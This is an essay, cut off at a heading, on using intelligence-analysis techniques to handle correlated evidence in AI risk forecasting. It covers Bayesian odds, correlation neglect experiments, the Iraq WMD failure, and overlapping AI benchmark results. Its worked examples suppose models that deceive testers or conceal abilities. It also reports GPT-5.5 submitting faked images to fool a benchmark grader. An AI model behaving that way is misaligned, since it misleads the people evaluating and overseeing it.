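# Intelligence-Analysis Methods for Correlated Evidence in AI Risk Forecasting

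## What goes wrong when correlated evidence is counted as independent?

Intelligence analysts draw conclusions about foreign governments, armed groups and other subjects from information that is incomplete and sometimes false. Two reports may reach an analyst by different routes but come from the same informant, in which case the second adds little or nothing to the first. Agencies have long had to deal with this problem, and some of their methods are structured analytic techniques, which are written, step-by-step procedures for laying out and testing an analyst's reasoning. The best known, analysis of competing hypotheses, rates each item of evidence against every hypothesis in a table. The CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles that Richards Heuer wrote for the agency's analysts between 1978 and 1986, covers some of the psychology behind such techniques.

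Forecasting tournaments come from a separate tradition. Many people give probabilities for defined questions, such as whether two countries will sign a treaty by a certain date, and the organisers score their forecasts once the outcomes are known. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of high accuracy in these tournaments.

Some forecasters estimate AI risk, the chance that AI systems cause serious harm, including human extinction. The worst outcomes have never happened, so there is no record of past cases, and forecasters rely on indirect evidence such as test results, incident reports, company documents and expert opinion. Much of this evidence comes from a few companies, which train the most capable models, run many of the tests on them and decide what to publish. One experiment at one company can reach a forecaster as a technical paper, a news story, a remark in an interview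 and the reason behind a colleague's estimate. A forecaster who counts these as four independent findings will be far too confident.

### Several items with one origin, and one item with several uses

Items of evidence share an origin when they depend on the same source, instrument, data or assumption, so that one error would affect them all. For example, three papers that rely on the same faulty test share an origin, even if different teams wrote them. Treating such items as independent counts the same information more than once, which makes the answer to a single question too extreme.

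A different problem can arise when one item of evidence bears on several questions. Suppose a company discloses that its new model deceived the people testing it. A forecaster might reasonably raise both the probability of a serious accident and the probability that the company withdraws the model, but treating the two events as independent would be a mistake. Say there is a 50% chance that the tests revealed a real tendency to deceive and a 50% chance that they were flawed. Each event has a 60% chance if the tendency is real and a 10% chance if it is not, and nothing else links them. Each event's probability is correctly 35%, but multiplying the two gives about 12% for both happening. The correct figure is 18.5%, because both events are more likely if the tendency is real.

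### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows exactly what double-counting costs. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, described a trial of the rule in which he took part as a CIA analyst. The trial used this form:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of one hypothesis relative to another before the new evidence arrives. Odds of 1 to 4 in favour of a hypothesis mean a probability of 20%. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. In Zlotnick's example, an analyst thinks foreign troops are twice as likely to deploy to a border if war is imminent as if it is not. The ratio is 2, so seeing them deploy doubles the odds of war. Evidence is diagnostic when it is much more probable under one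 hypothesis than the other, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

The analysts in the CIA trial supplied only likelihood ratios. A computer multiplied the odds by each ratio in turn, using the result as the prior odds for the next item. This procedure is sound only if the items are conditionally independent, meaning that if you knew which hypothesis was true, learning one item would tell you nothing about another. If they aren't, the analyst has to estimate how probable the second item is under each hypothesis *given the first*, and the resulting ratio may be very different.

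Take a forecaster who gives odds of 1 to 4 that a new AI model conceals some of its abilities during tests. Three reports arrive that it does, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. If they are conditionally independent, the odds become

1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16, or 16 to 1, a probability of 94%.

If the second and third reports merely repeat the first, they were bound to appear once it had, whichever hypothesis is true. Their ratios are 1, and the sum is

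1/4 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 1, or 1 to 1, a probability of 50%.

Forecasters often will not know whether reports are independent or copied, and even a modest suspicion of copying matters a great deal. Suppose that each report has an 80% chance of appearing if the model conceals abilities and a 20% chance if it does not, and that there is a 10% chance that all three are copies of a single report. The combined likelihood ratio falls from 64 to about 20, and the probability of concealment from 94% to 83%. With an even chance of copying, the probability is 61%, much nearer to the 50% for reports known to be copies than to the 94% for independent ones. The drop is large because false reports agree far more often through copying than by coincidence. If the model does not conceal abilities, three independent reports would all wrongly say that it does only 0.8% of the time, whereas three copies would do so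 20% of the time.

When sources are independent, their agreement can be strong evidence. *From Unreliable Sources*, an essay on how intelligence services use human informants, describes a source who cannot remember a seven-digit code and blurts out a guess. The guess is worthless on its own, but if another source with no link to the first blurts out the same seven digits, the chance of a coincidental match is one in ten million. The analyst still has to rule out a common explanation, such as both people having recited the phone number of a local taxi firm.

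### Agreement and dependence

Accurate sources often agree even when they share no origin, so frequent agreement is not enough to identify a shared origin. Suppose two teams test AI models for concealed abilities, using entirely separate methods. Half of all models conceal something, and each team flags 80% of those and 20% of the rest. Each team flags half the models overall, but when one team flags a model, the other does so 68% of the time. Their results are correlated only because both depend on whether the model conceals abilities. Among models that do, or among models that don't, one team's result gives no information about the other's, so the forecaster may multiply the two teams' likelihood ratios. Multiplying them would be wrong if the teams tended to make the same mistakes on the same models.

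Evidence can also be dependent without copying or a common instrument. Zlotnick described a big power that threatens a small neighbour, issues grim warnings, puts its forces on alert and then moves troops to the border. The troop movements are weaker evidence of invasion than they seem in hindsight, because the earlier events have already all but ruled out the possibility that the big power is applying no extreme pressure. The remaining no-invasion hypothesis is that it will press its neighbour as hard as it can short of invading, which would also involve moving troops. The likelihood ratio for the troop movements is therefore close to 1. Zlotnick's remedy was to split a catch-all hypothesis such as "no invasion" into narrower ones, within which the items of evidence are closer to being independent. "The model is safe" is a similar catch-all because it covers both a model that never misbehaves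 and one that misbehaves only in artificial tests.

Dependence sometimes makes two pieces of evidence stronger together than they would be if they were independent. Suppose two detectors look for deception in a model's answers, and each goes off for 80% of deceptive answers and 20% of honest ones. Each alarm has a likelihood ratio of 4, so two independent alarms would have a ratio of 16. But suppose one detector gives its false alarms mainly on long answers and the other mainly on short ones. Both might then go off for only 1% of honest answers, instead of the 4% that independence implies. If the detectors are still independent on deceptive answers, the two alarms together have a ratio of 64. Starting from odds of 1 to 4 that an answer is deceptive, they raise the odds to 16 to 1, whereas independent alarms would raise them to 4 to 1.

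*Fusing Data with Correlations* (2015), a study of how to combine databases that contain errors, argues that a claim found in two near-duplicate sources deserves little more belief than a claim found in only one. It also argues that when two sources cover mostly different ground, a claim's absence from one of them should count little against the claim.

A forecaster who discovers that sources share an origin still doesn't know how large a correction to make. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) proves a mathematical version of this. If all one knows is that a common origin is the only link between some sources, any pattern of correlation between them is still possible. The forecaster has to find out how errors at the origin would affect each report.

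### What ten correlated measurements are worth

For one common situation there is a simple formula. Suppose *n* people measure the same quantity, their errors are equally large on average, and every pair of errors has the same correlation *r*. If the variance of each error (its average squared size) is σ², the variance of the average of all the measurements is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of *m* independent measurements has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent measurements:

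m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Suppose ten teams estimate how long a task an AI model can complete, and all use the same set of tasks. If those tasks are unusually easy for the model, all ten estimates will be too high. If the correlation between the estimates' errors is *r* = 0.8, the ten estimates are equivalent to 10/8.2, or about 1.2, independent ones. Adding more teams would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, which here is 1.25.

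| Correlation between errors | Worth of 10 measurements | Worth of 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Even a correlation of 0.2 makes a hundred measurements worth fewer than five independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived such limits in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* for sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) concluded in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* that one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

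The formula is for averaging measurements, not for combining likelihood ratios. In the example with one chance in ten of copying, the three reports have a correlation of 0.1 under either hypothesis, which makes them equivalent to 2.5 independent reports under the formula. With a likelihood ratio of 4 per report, the combined ratio would be 4^2.5, or 32. The correct combined ratio was about 20, so an analyst who used the formula would still overcount the evidence.

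### Experiments on correlation neglect

Economists call treating correlated information as independent "correlation neglect". *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested for it in an experiment that gave subjects all the information they needed to avoid it. The subjects, mostly students in Bonn, estimated the number of items in an imaginary container and earned more the closer they came. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate that was right on average. One group saw all four estimates. The other group saw A's estimate and reports from three intermediaries, each of which had averaged A's estimate with one other computer's. The instructions explained this with a diagram, and subjects had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

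In one task, the four computers gave estimates of 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. Subjects in the correlated group saw computer A's 12 and then the average of 12 with each of the other estimates, which came to 10.5, 11 and 6. They could recover the originals with easy arithmetic (doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12 gives 9), but simply averaging the four numbers they saw gives 9.88, because A's estimate is part of all four. The median answer was 8 in the group that saw the computers' estimates directly and 9.2 in the correlated group. In another task, A's estimate was much too low, and the correlated group's median was too low as well, at 6,750 compared with 7,232 in the other group.

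In the 2013 version of their paper, Enke and Zimmermann pointed out that people who neglect correlation are still right on average over many tasks, but move too far towards whatever the much-repeated source reported. AI forecasters who neglect correlation could therefore be too alarmed or not alarmed enough, depending on which findings get repeated.

To compare tasks, Enke and Zimmermann scored each answer on a scale from 0 (the correct average) to 1 (treating the reports as fully independent). They then varied the conditions, with 46 or 47 people in each.

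| Condition, with correlated reports | Median score |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 0.68 |
| Payments tripled | 0.65 |
| Hint to think about what the intermediaries do | 0.09 |
| Instruction to work out the average of the four computers | 0.00 |
| Subjects switch between correlated and independent layouts | 0.02 |
| Fewer computers and intermediaries | 0.00 |

The group that saw the four computers directly had a median of 0.05. Neither money nor practice over ten tasks made a difference. Getting people to notice the problem helped a lot, and the hint "Think carefully about what the intermediaries do!" did this without explaining how to solve it. The medians somewhat overstate how well these remedies worked. The average score was 0.62 without help, and it fell by 0.37 with the hint and by 0.29 with the explicit instruction, so a fair amount of double-counting remained in both cases.

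In a further variation, the intermediaries multiplied independent estimates by 1.5 before passing them on, and nearly all subjects corrected for this. In another, machines added a known number to the correlated reports. Subjects subtracted the number but still double-counted the overlapping information. Analysts vetting their sources may likewise be good at spotting a biased source but still miss an overlap between two sources, so skill at the first task shouldn't be taken as a sign of skill at the second.

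Trading did not correct the error either. Enke and Zimmermann had 288 people, in groups of four buyers and four sellers, trade assets whose value they had to infer from the same kinds of report. Although the traders learned the true value after every round, prices in the correlated markets were still skewed toward A's estimate, and were no better by the tenth round. The error persisted even though nearly half the traders in a typical group had roughly correct beliefs. Each person could trade only a few assets, and no one could both buy and sell, so a less restricted market might do better.

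In the experiment closest to ordinary forecasting, subjects read newspaper articles and estimated Germany's 2012 economic growth. Everyone read about a joint forecast of 0.9% by several research institutes, and some also read about an earlier forecast of 1.3% by one of those institutes. The article on the joint forecast listed the members, so readers could see the overlap. The median estimate was 0.82% among those who read only about the joint forecast and 0.28 percentage points higher among those who read both articles. Estimates hardly changed when Enke and Zimmermann gave another group a separate question that only the article on the earlier forecast could answer, which suggests that readers weren't using that forecast just because they assumed the experimenters had a reason for including it. An AI risk forecaster is in much the same position after reading a survey of the evidence and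 then one of the studies it covers.

People do sometimes notice correlation. *Correlation Concern* (2021) cites an experiment by Epstein and Halevy in which many subjects preferred bets that did not depend on how two things were correlated. They seem to have sensed a difficulty and avoided it, but a forecaster with a deadline may not have that option. The form of the information also matters. In *How to Alleviate Correlation Neglect*, Weber, Laudenbach and Ungeheuer found that investors ignored the correlation between assets when they read a description of the probabilities, but took it into account when they drew sample outcomes for the assets together.

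AI systems are becoming a source of overlapping evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who wrongly treats an AI's signal as independent of their own. The person takes agreement as confirmation and counts the shared information twice. Assuming independence is harmless only when the two signals don't overlap. A forecaster who asks a chatbot for a second opinion may well be consulting a model trained on the articles they have just read.

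People also make the opposite error, so heavy discounting is not a safe default. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, start from the observation that people fail to see how two weak signs of a rare event can together be strong evidence for it. If an event has a probability of 1%, one sign with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises it only to about 9%, which still seems unlikely. A second sign of the same strength, if independent of the first, raises it to about 50%.

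## How do intelligence analysts check whether sources are independent?

Intelligence analysts mostly check sources one at a time. US agencies have written procedures for judging how reliable a source is, how a report reached the analyst and which assumptions a conclusion rests on. These checks can reveal that two reports are connected, but none of the main procedures includes a direct question about whether they share an origin. Many of the current rules date from after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which exposed how badly the agencies had misjudged the country's weapons. Part of their mistake was treating repeated claims as confirmed.

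### The Iraq weapons estimate

In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, the US intelligence agencies issued a joint assessment called a National Intelligence Estimate. They judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons and mobile facilities for making them, and was producing chemical weapons again. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found no evidence for the nuclear or biological claims, no substantial chemical stockpiles, and no credible signs of new chemical weapons production.

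Several official inquiries tried to explain the intelligence failure on Iraq. Senate Intelligence Committee staff interviewed more than 200 people for the *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). To avoid hindsight, they tried to ignore post-war discoveries until they had finished judging the pre-war material. Lord Butler led a British review the same year. The WMD Commission, a US presidential commission, followed in 2005, and its *Case Study* of Iraq covers sources in the most detail.

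Nearly all of the agencies' information about the mobile biological facilities came from one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. German intelligence officers questioned him and passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which circulated it. The WMD Commission found that the DIA's human intelligence service did not even try to validate his reporting, according to findings reproduced on the website OnTheIssues. Doubts about his reporting emerged well before the October estimate, but analysts resisted them. The commission concluded that CIA analysts had relied on Curveball too heavily because his stories matched what they already believed. More doubts surfaced after the estimate, and intelligence leaders failed to pass them on to Secretary of State Colin Powell before he presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations.

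Another informant besides Curveball also fabricated information. The DIA circulated a report from him and later discredited him. His information still appeared in the October estimate, and again in Powell's speech almost a year after the DIA had rejected him as a source. Analysts went on using the report because no general rule required agencies to recall one when its source turned out to be lying.

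The commission also read articles from the President's Daily Brief, a morning digest for the president that the White House had withheld from the Senate committee. It noted that "a daily drumbeat of reports" on one topic looks like confirmation even when they all come from the same source.

Forged documents describing a deal for Iraq to buy uranium from Niger caused a separate error. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, analysts at the State Department thought by October 2002 that the documents were probably not authentic. The CIA did not obtain and examine them until well after they became available, and meanwhile it continued to assess that Iraq was seeking uranium from Africa. On 7 March 2003 the head of the UN's nuclear agency told the Security Council that the documents were forgeries, and the CIA agreed four days later.

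The British government had also concluded that Iraq was seeking African uranium. Butler's review found that the forged documents did not undermine this assessment, because the British did not have them when they made it. An American analyst who knew only that the British agreed would have needed to find out whether their conclusion was based on separate evidence or on the same documents.

### Layering, and one assumption behind three judgements

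Agencies also repeat themselves by building new assessments on old ones. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned* quotes the Senate committee's complaint that they did this "without carrying forward the uncertainties of the underlying judgments", a practice known as layering. For example, one analyst writes that a claim is probably true, a second cites that paper as if the claim were certain, and a third builds on the second analyst's paper.

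In an example from Heuer, a report has a 75% chance of being true and, if it is true, a further event has a 75% chance of happening. The chance that the report is true and the event follows is 56%, but an analyst who forgets the first uncertainty will put it at 75%. With a third step of the same strength, the chance falls to 42%. So if nothing else supports a conclusion, it can be more likely wrong than right even though every step seemed probable. In *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* (1982), an analysis of how courts should weigh testimony, Schum and Martin showed that a chain of reasoning can be no stronger than its weakest step, wherever that step falls, as long as each step depends only on the one before.

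Layering also hides shared origins, since two papers that each cite the same earlier assessment look like two analyses that agree.

On Iraq, the most important layer was the assumption that the country was hiding weapons. Analysts had little reliable information, so they started from Iraq's history. It had used chemical weapons, had hidden weapons programmes both before and after the 1991 Gulf War, and had never accounted for some of its declared stockpiles. After that war, the agencies discovered that its nuclear programme had been far more advanced than any intelligence service had thought. The WMD Commission considered it reasonable to hypothesise that Iraq was hiding weapons again, but found that the hypothesis "hardened into a presumption" and that analysts began to demand proof that Iraq did *not* have them.

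The presumption affected all three judgements. It made Curveball's story about biological weapons easy to believe. On chemical weapons, the agencies estimated that the stockpile was probably at least 100 tonnes and possibly 500, while admitting in the same sentence that they had little specific information about it.

The nuclear judgement rested mainly on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, because they could be used that way and because Iraq was good at hiding its nuclear work. Yet the tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Iraq said the new tubes were for rockets too, but analysts dismissed this as a cover story and counted it in favour of the centrifuge theory. Iraq would have said the same thing whether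 or not it was true, so the statement had a likelihood ratio close to 1. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the tubes were most likely for 81-millimetre rockets.

The Senate Intelligence Committee examined the estimate's judgement that the agencies were seeing only part of Iraq's weapons effort because Iraq was working hard to conceal the rest. Analysts who accept this judgement will not be troubled when they fail to find evidence, whichever type of weapon they are looking for.

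A shared assumption like this makes it much more likely that several judgements will be wrong together. Suppose each of the three judgements had a 70% chance of being right. If they were independent, the chance of all three being wrong would be 2.7%. If they all depended on a single assumption, and so were right or wrong together, it would be 30%. A policymaker who saw alarming findings from nuclear, biological and chemical specialists might well have thought the findings supported one another.

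### Evidence that repeats and evidence that adds

Heuer warned long before the Iraq estimate that reports may agree only because they are redundant or because they come from a small or biased sample. He suggested that analysts ask how likely it is that further reports would agree with the ones they have. If they can't tell how representative their evidence is, they should have low confidence in it, however consistent it is.

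David Schum and Anne Martin distinguished two ways in which one item of evidence can repeat another. Testimony is "corroboratively redundant" when two witnesses report the same event, and "cumulatively redundant" when they report different events, one of which makes the other very likely anyway. For example, if one witness credibly places the defendant at the scene of a crime, a second witness who found the defendant's coat there adds little. Testimony that isn't redundant adds its full value, or more. In another of their examples, one witness reports finding the defendant's revolver beside the victim's body in the defendant's flat, and another reports hearing what sounded like a revolver shot from the window. The first report makes the second stronger evidence than it would be alone.

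Two honest witnesses who have never met can still give redundant evidence, because they are reporting the same event. Suppose a country has an 80% chance of buying a certain machine if it has a weapons programme and a 20% chance if it does not. Proof of the purchase would then have a likelihood ratio of 4. Two informants report the purchase, and each is right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors. The first report has a ratio of about 2.8, but the second multiplies the odds by only 1.3 more, for a combined ratio of 3.8. Treating the reports as independent evidence of a weapons programme would give 8.1. The combined ratio can never exceed 4, however many informants report the purchase, because even certainty about the purchase would not show what the machine is for.

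The value of the second report depends on how good the first one was. If the first informant was guessing, the second report keeps its full ratio of 2.8. Schum and Martin found that double-counting is most serious when the first witness is highly credible. They also found that if the reported event is rare, the first witness must be even more credible before the second report becomes worthless. Ignoring redundancy between related events can inflate the evidence, but with some combinations of witness credibility it leads people to undervalue the second report.

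Their experiments give a practical reason for written procedures. People who had to combine a lot of evidence in their heads double-counted redundant testimony, and some treated contradictory testimony as corroboration. These errors did not occur when people judged the same evidence in small logical steps.

### The checks that analysts use

The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) sets out three checks for analysts to make on incoming reports.

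In a **source check**, an analyst examines where a report came from. For a report from an informant, the analyst asks who wrote it, what access the informant had to the information, how good the informant's earlier reports were and what the informant's motives might be. The analyst also considers whether the officer who handled the informant added opinions or misunderstood something. Analysts check the translator's skill and knowledge of slang for intercepted conversations, the author's record, purpose and biases for published material, and the limits of the equipment for sensor data. The primer recommends a source check as soon as the analyst first reviews the information and, if time allows, another once there is a draft.

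A **quality-of-information check** assesses a report's content separately from its source, because an excellent source may openly pass on third- or fourth-hand information. The analyst asks whether the information is first-, second- or third-hand, what has changed in the data since collection, whether it fits earlier information and whether someone might be trying to deceive. The analyst also asks whether a different type of collection, such as satellite images or intercepted calls, supports an informant's report. To guard against layering, the primer recommends repeating the check from time to time so that assumptions and weak judgements don't turn into accepted facts.

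In a **relevance check**, the analyst asks whether the information bears on the main question or a secondary one, whether it makes sense given what the analyst knows, and what would explain any conflict with earlier information.

The primer warns that analysts reviewing the quality of information can fall for circular reporting, in which one report arrives through several channels and appears to confirm itself. However, none of its questions is designed to detect this. The question about first-, second- and third-hand information comes closest, since two second-hand reports may well share a first-hand source. The question about other types of collection helps but is not enough. If an informant reports a rumour and an official repeats it on a tapped phone line, two types of collection have picked up the same rumour. Asking whether a report fits earlier information can even mislead analysts,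 because a competent liar's reports will be consistent with each other.

The DIA wrote its primer as a companion to the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, which has a broader version of the quality-of-information check, summarised in the online guide *Quality of Information Check*. Analysts list all their sources by type and date, identify the most critical ones and check that these have enough corroboration. They also flag any report that an agency has recalled and review the analysis built on it, which might have caught the second fabricator in the Iraq case. Flagging a report may not be enough to remove its influence on analysts. Heuer described experiments in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and received feedback unrelated to their performance. They kept their false impressions of their own ability even after learning that the feedback was meaningless.

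The CIA's primer also contains the **key assumptions check**. A key assumption is a hypothesis that analysts accept as true and rely on in their assessment, often without realising it. According to the online guide *Key Assumptions Check*, analysts begin by writing down their current conclusion where everyone can see it. They then list every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the conclusion to hold, and challenge each one. Finally, they keep only the premises that the conclusion needs and consider what circumstances would make them false.

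This procedure is the best suited to finding a shared assumption, but analysts normally apply it to one conclusion at a time. If the nuclear, biological and chemical specialists had each done it properly in 2002, all three lists might have included the premise that Iraq was hiding weapons as it had before. Each group would have seen a weakness in its own conclusion, but someone would still have had to compare the lists to see that the agencies' main judgements could all be wrong for the same reason.

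### What changed after the inquiries

A 2004 law created a director of national intelligence to oversee US intelligence agencies. The director's office (ODNI) issued directives on analysis and sourcing in 2007 and revised them in January 2015.

ODNI's directive *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* requires a numbered endnote whenever a judgement or a level of confidence depends on a source. The endnote should cite the most original usable source. If analysts follow this rule, two papers that rely on the same report should both cite it, and a reader can spot the overlap by comparing their endnotes. The directive also requires analysts to describe factors that affect a source's quality, such as access, motivation and possible bias.

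The directive comes closest to addressing independence in its advice on source summary statements, which describe the sources as a whole. These should cover which sources matter most and which are "meaningfully corroborative or conflicting". An analyst cannot judge corroboration properly without considering whether the sources share an origin, but the directive does not define meaningful corroboration or provide a test for shared origin. Summary statements are also only "strongly encouraged", whereas endnotes are compulsory.

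The companion directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, is more useful against layering. Analysts must distinguish information from their assumptions and judgements. They should state any assumption an argument depends on and explain what would follow if it were wrong. They should also assess plausible alternative hypotheses and explain how uncertainties affect their conclusions. Under these rules, an analyst who relies on an earlier paper's conclusion should present it as a judgement and state its uncertainty.

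In one passage, the directive allows analysts to base their confidence partly on the "quantity and quality of source material", without mentioning whether the material overlaps. A careless reader could conclude that ten reports from one informant justify more confidence than two reports from unconnected sources.

A newer standard, which ODNI issued in 2017 and revised in December 2024, deals with published and commercially available information. According to Pangea Research, it covers how analysts should document their use of AI tools and cite information that a commercial data provider has combined and repackaged. Repackaging makes circular reporting easy because several vendors can sell the same original record under different names.

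The agencies must also review their own work against the analytic standards, and analysts who believe a paper breaches them can complain to an ombudsman at ODNI. The U.S. Code's *Collection, Analysis, and Sharing of Intelligence* now requires reports on the number and themes of these complaints. Structured analytic techniques became much more common after the Iraq failure, but Artner, Girven and Bruce found in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that agencies were not routinely measuring whether the techniques improved analysis.

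### Five things that two reports can share

These procedures already include most of the questions needed to test for independence. Analysts have to ask them about two reports together, instead of about each report alone, to see whether the reports share an origin, a channel, an instrument, an assumption or an incentive.

| Shared | Question about the two reports | Nearest question in the existing procedures |
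|---|---|---|
| Origin | Do both go back to the same person, document or observation? | Is the information first-, second- or third-hand? |
| Channel | Did the same officer, translator, agency or publisher handle both? | Who wrote or translated the report, and what has changed since collection? |
| Instrument | Did the same sensor, test or data set produce both? | What are the limits of the equipment, and how often does it collect? |
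| Assumption | Would both lose their force if one belief were false? | Which premises must be true for the conclusion to hold? |
| Incentive | Would both sources gain from making the same claim? | What is the source's motivation? |

A shared channel is easy to overlook when the original sources are clearly different people. The DIA circulated the reports of both Curveball and the second fabricator, so anyone who treated the two as independent was relying on the same agency's quality control for both. The DIA failed to vet Curveball, and it failed to stop the second fabricator's claims from spreading after it had discredited him.

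A change in how an instrument collects data can look like a change in the world. If satellites start to photograph a site every day instead of every month, analysts will see more lorries there even if traffic has not increased. Two teams studying the same photographs will both report a rise in activity. The Defense Intelligence Agency primer has analysts ask whether the satellites' collection frequency has changed recently, which should catch this error if both teams ask.

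Sources with the same incentives can agree without ever having been in contact. Two exiles who want foreign help to overthrow the same government both have reason to exaggerate its weapons. Schum and Martin showed that testimony is worth more when it goes against the witness's own preferences. An official who confirms an exile's claim but would rather deny it therefore supports the claim more than a second exile does. A motive to make a claim doesn't prove that the claim is false, and Schum and Martin distinguished bias from lying.

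When two reports have something in common, how much to discount them depends on how likely an error is to affect both. A shared translator, for example, hardly matters if the important part of each document is a table of figures, but matters a great deal if the conclusion depends on whether a verb means "plan" or "consider".

### When analysts cannot see who the source is

Secrecy is the greatest obstacle to all these checks. Agencies hide informants' identities to protect them, even from most of the analysts who use their reports. *Quality of Information Check* quotes the Senate committee's finding that analysts across the agencies were "relying instead on nonspecific source lines", which are brief descriptions that omit identifying details. An analyst can't examine the motives and record of a person described only as having indirect access to officials. Two reports with that description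 might come from one person or two, and reports with different descriptions might come from the same person.

The sourcing directive only partly helps readers judge whether sources are independent. An endnote must name the agency that published a report, or the country whose intelligence service supplied it, but not the person who provided the information. ODNI also allows analysts to leave out details that are too secret for the paper, and requires them to remove all sourcing information from public versions. People outside government are therefore the least likely to notice when several published claims come from one informant.

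The officers who collect the information usually know more about their sources than analysts do. An analyst could ask them whether two reports come from the same person, or from people who know each other, and they could answer without revealing a name. This is harder when a foreign service controls the source, as with Curveball, because the American collectors may not know either. An analyst who gets no answer should allow for some chance that the reports are copies. That chance can make their agreement much weaker evidence, as the arithmetic of repeated reports shows.

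## Which pieces of AI evidence share an origin?

AI forecasters can usually identify their sources, because companies, testers and commentators publish under their own names, and many describe what they relied on. To find out whether two items share an origin, channel, instrument, assumption or incentive, a forecaster mainly needs to read the original pages. Doing this for the evidence of late 2026 reduces a long list of findings to a few groups, most of which involve Anthropic or OpenAI.

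### Two scores from one announcement

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, along with its scores on several benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI models). According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it scored 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. It also scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI completes a real freelance project at least as well as a paid professional. Anthropic's older Opus 5.5 scored about 21% on the same index.

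The model's scores on an exam and on a set of freelance jobs are less independent than they look. Anthropic reported both scores for the same model on the same day, and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI created both tests.

It matters less that the tests share makers than that Anthropic reported the results of both, because the tests work so differently. The exam's questions have fixed answers, whereas people compare each freelance deliverable with a professional's. Anthropic sells the model and chose which results to announce. The Center for AI Safety campaigns on the dangers of AI, so it also has a reason to publicise fast progress, though a different one.

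Anthropic also released Claude Mythos 5.2 that day. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cyberattacks. A finding about one therefore doesn't independently confirm a finding about the other.

The Remote Labor Index shows how a change in measurement conditions can exaggerate a trend. When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, The Decoder reported, Fable 5 held the record at 16.1%, up from the previous leader's 4.17%. But the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the newer models also had stronger scaffolding, the software that lets a model work as an agent. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes one addition, a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent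 it back for changes. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other models. Some of the jump from 4.17% to 16.1% probably came from these changes rather than from the model.

The choice of grader can matter even more. 新智元 reports that automated graders tested by the Center for AI Safety overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Opus 4.8 about 2.5-fold, though they ranked the models in roughly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, and a grader could detect this only by opening the 3D model itself. People graded the July results, so before comparing the 41.3% with them, a forecaster should check that people graded it too and that the scaffolding and budget were similar.

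### What outside testers add

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ran Fable 5.2 itself. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the model 65 points on an index of nine tests, the highest score among 74 models. Anthropic could not have misreported this score, but it isn't wholly independent of Anthropic's results, because one of the nine tests is HLE-Diamond, a revised 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam from the same makers. If the original questions leaked into the model's training data, the model's scores on both versions could be too high.

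Outsiders may also be testing a slightly different system. Fable's safeguards sometimes stop it from answering, and testers can then send the question to a weaker model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on roughly 8% of tasks when Artificial Analysis tested the earlier Fable 5. If the score is a simple average across tasks, this could lower it by at most about 8 percentage points, and probably by far less, since the weaker model would get many of the questions right.

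The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the model in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), calls its Remote Labor Index result a "large and important gain". He bases this only on Anthropic's own figure, so the review gives a forecaster no second measurement. More usefully, Mowshowitz points out that Opus 5.5 still slightly leads Fable 5.2 on AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA, two tests in which a judge evaluates finished work. On the Remote Labor Index, which also evaluates finished work, Fable 5.2 did about twice as well as Opus 5.5. Either the tests measure different skills or their graders have different preferences, and in both cases a forecaster learns more from all three results than from one.

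The best separate check on the freelance results comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tried to hand its own staff's work to AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average on tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested, including the two in the title, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Epoch supplied the tasks, the standard and the grading, so a mistake by Anthropic or the Center for AI Safety would not affect the results. However, both studies rely on Epoch's standard, so if Epoch is an unusually demanding employer, both will make AI look worse than it would elsewhere.

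### Four publications from METR

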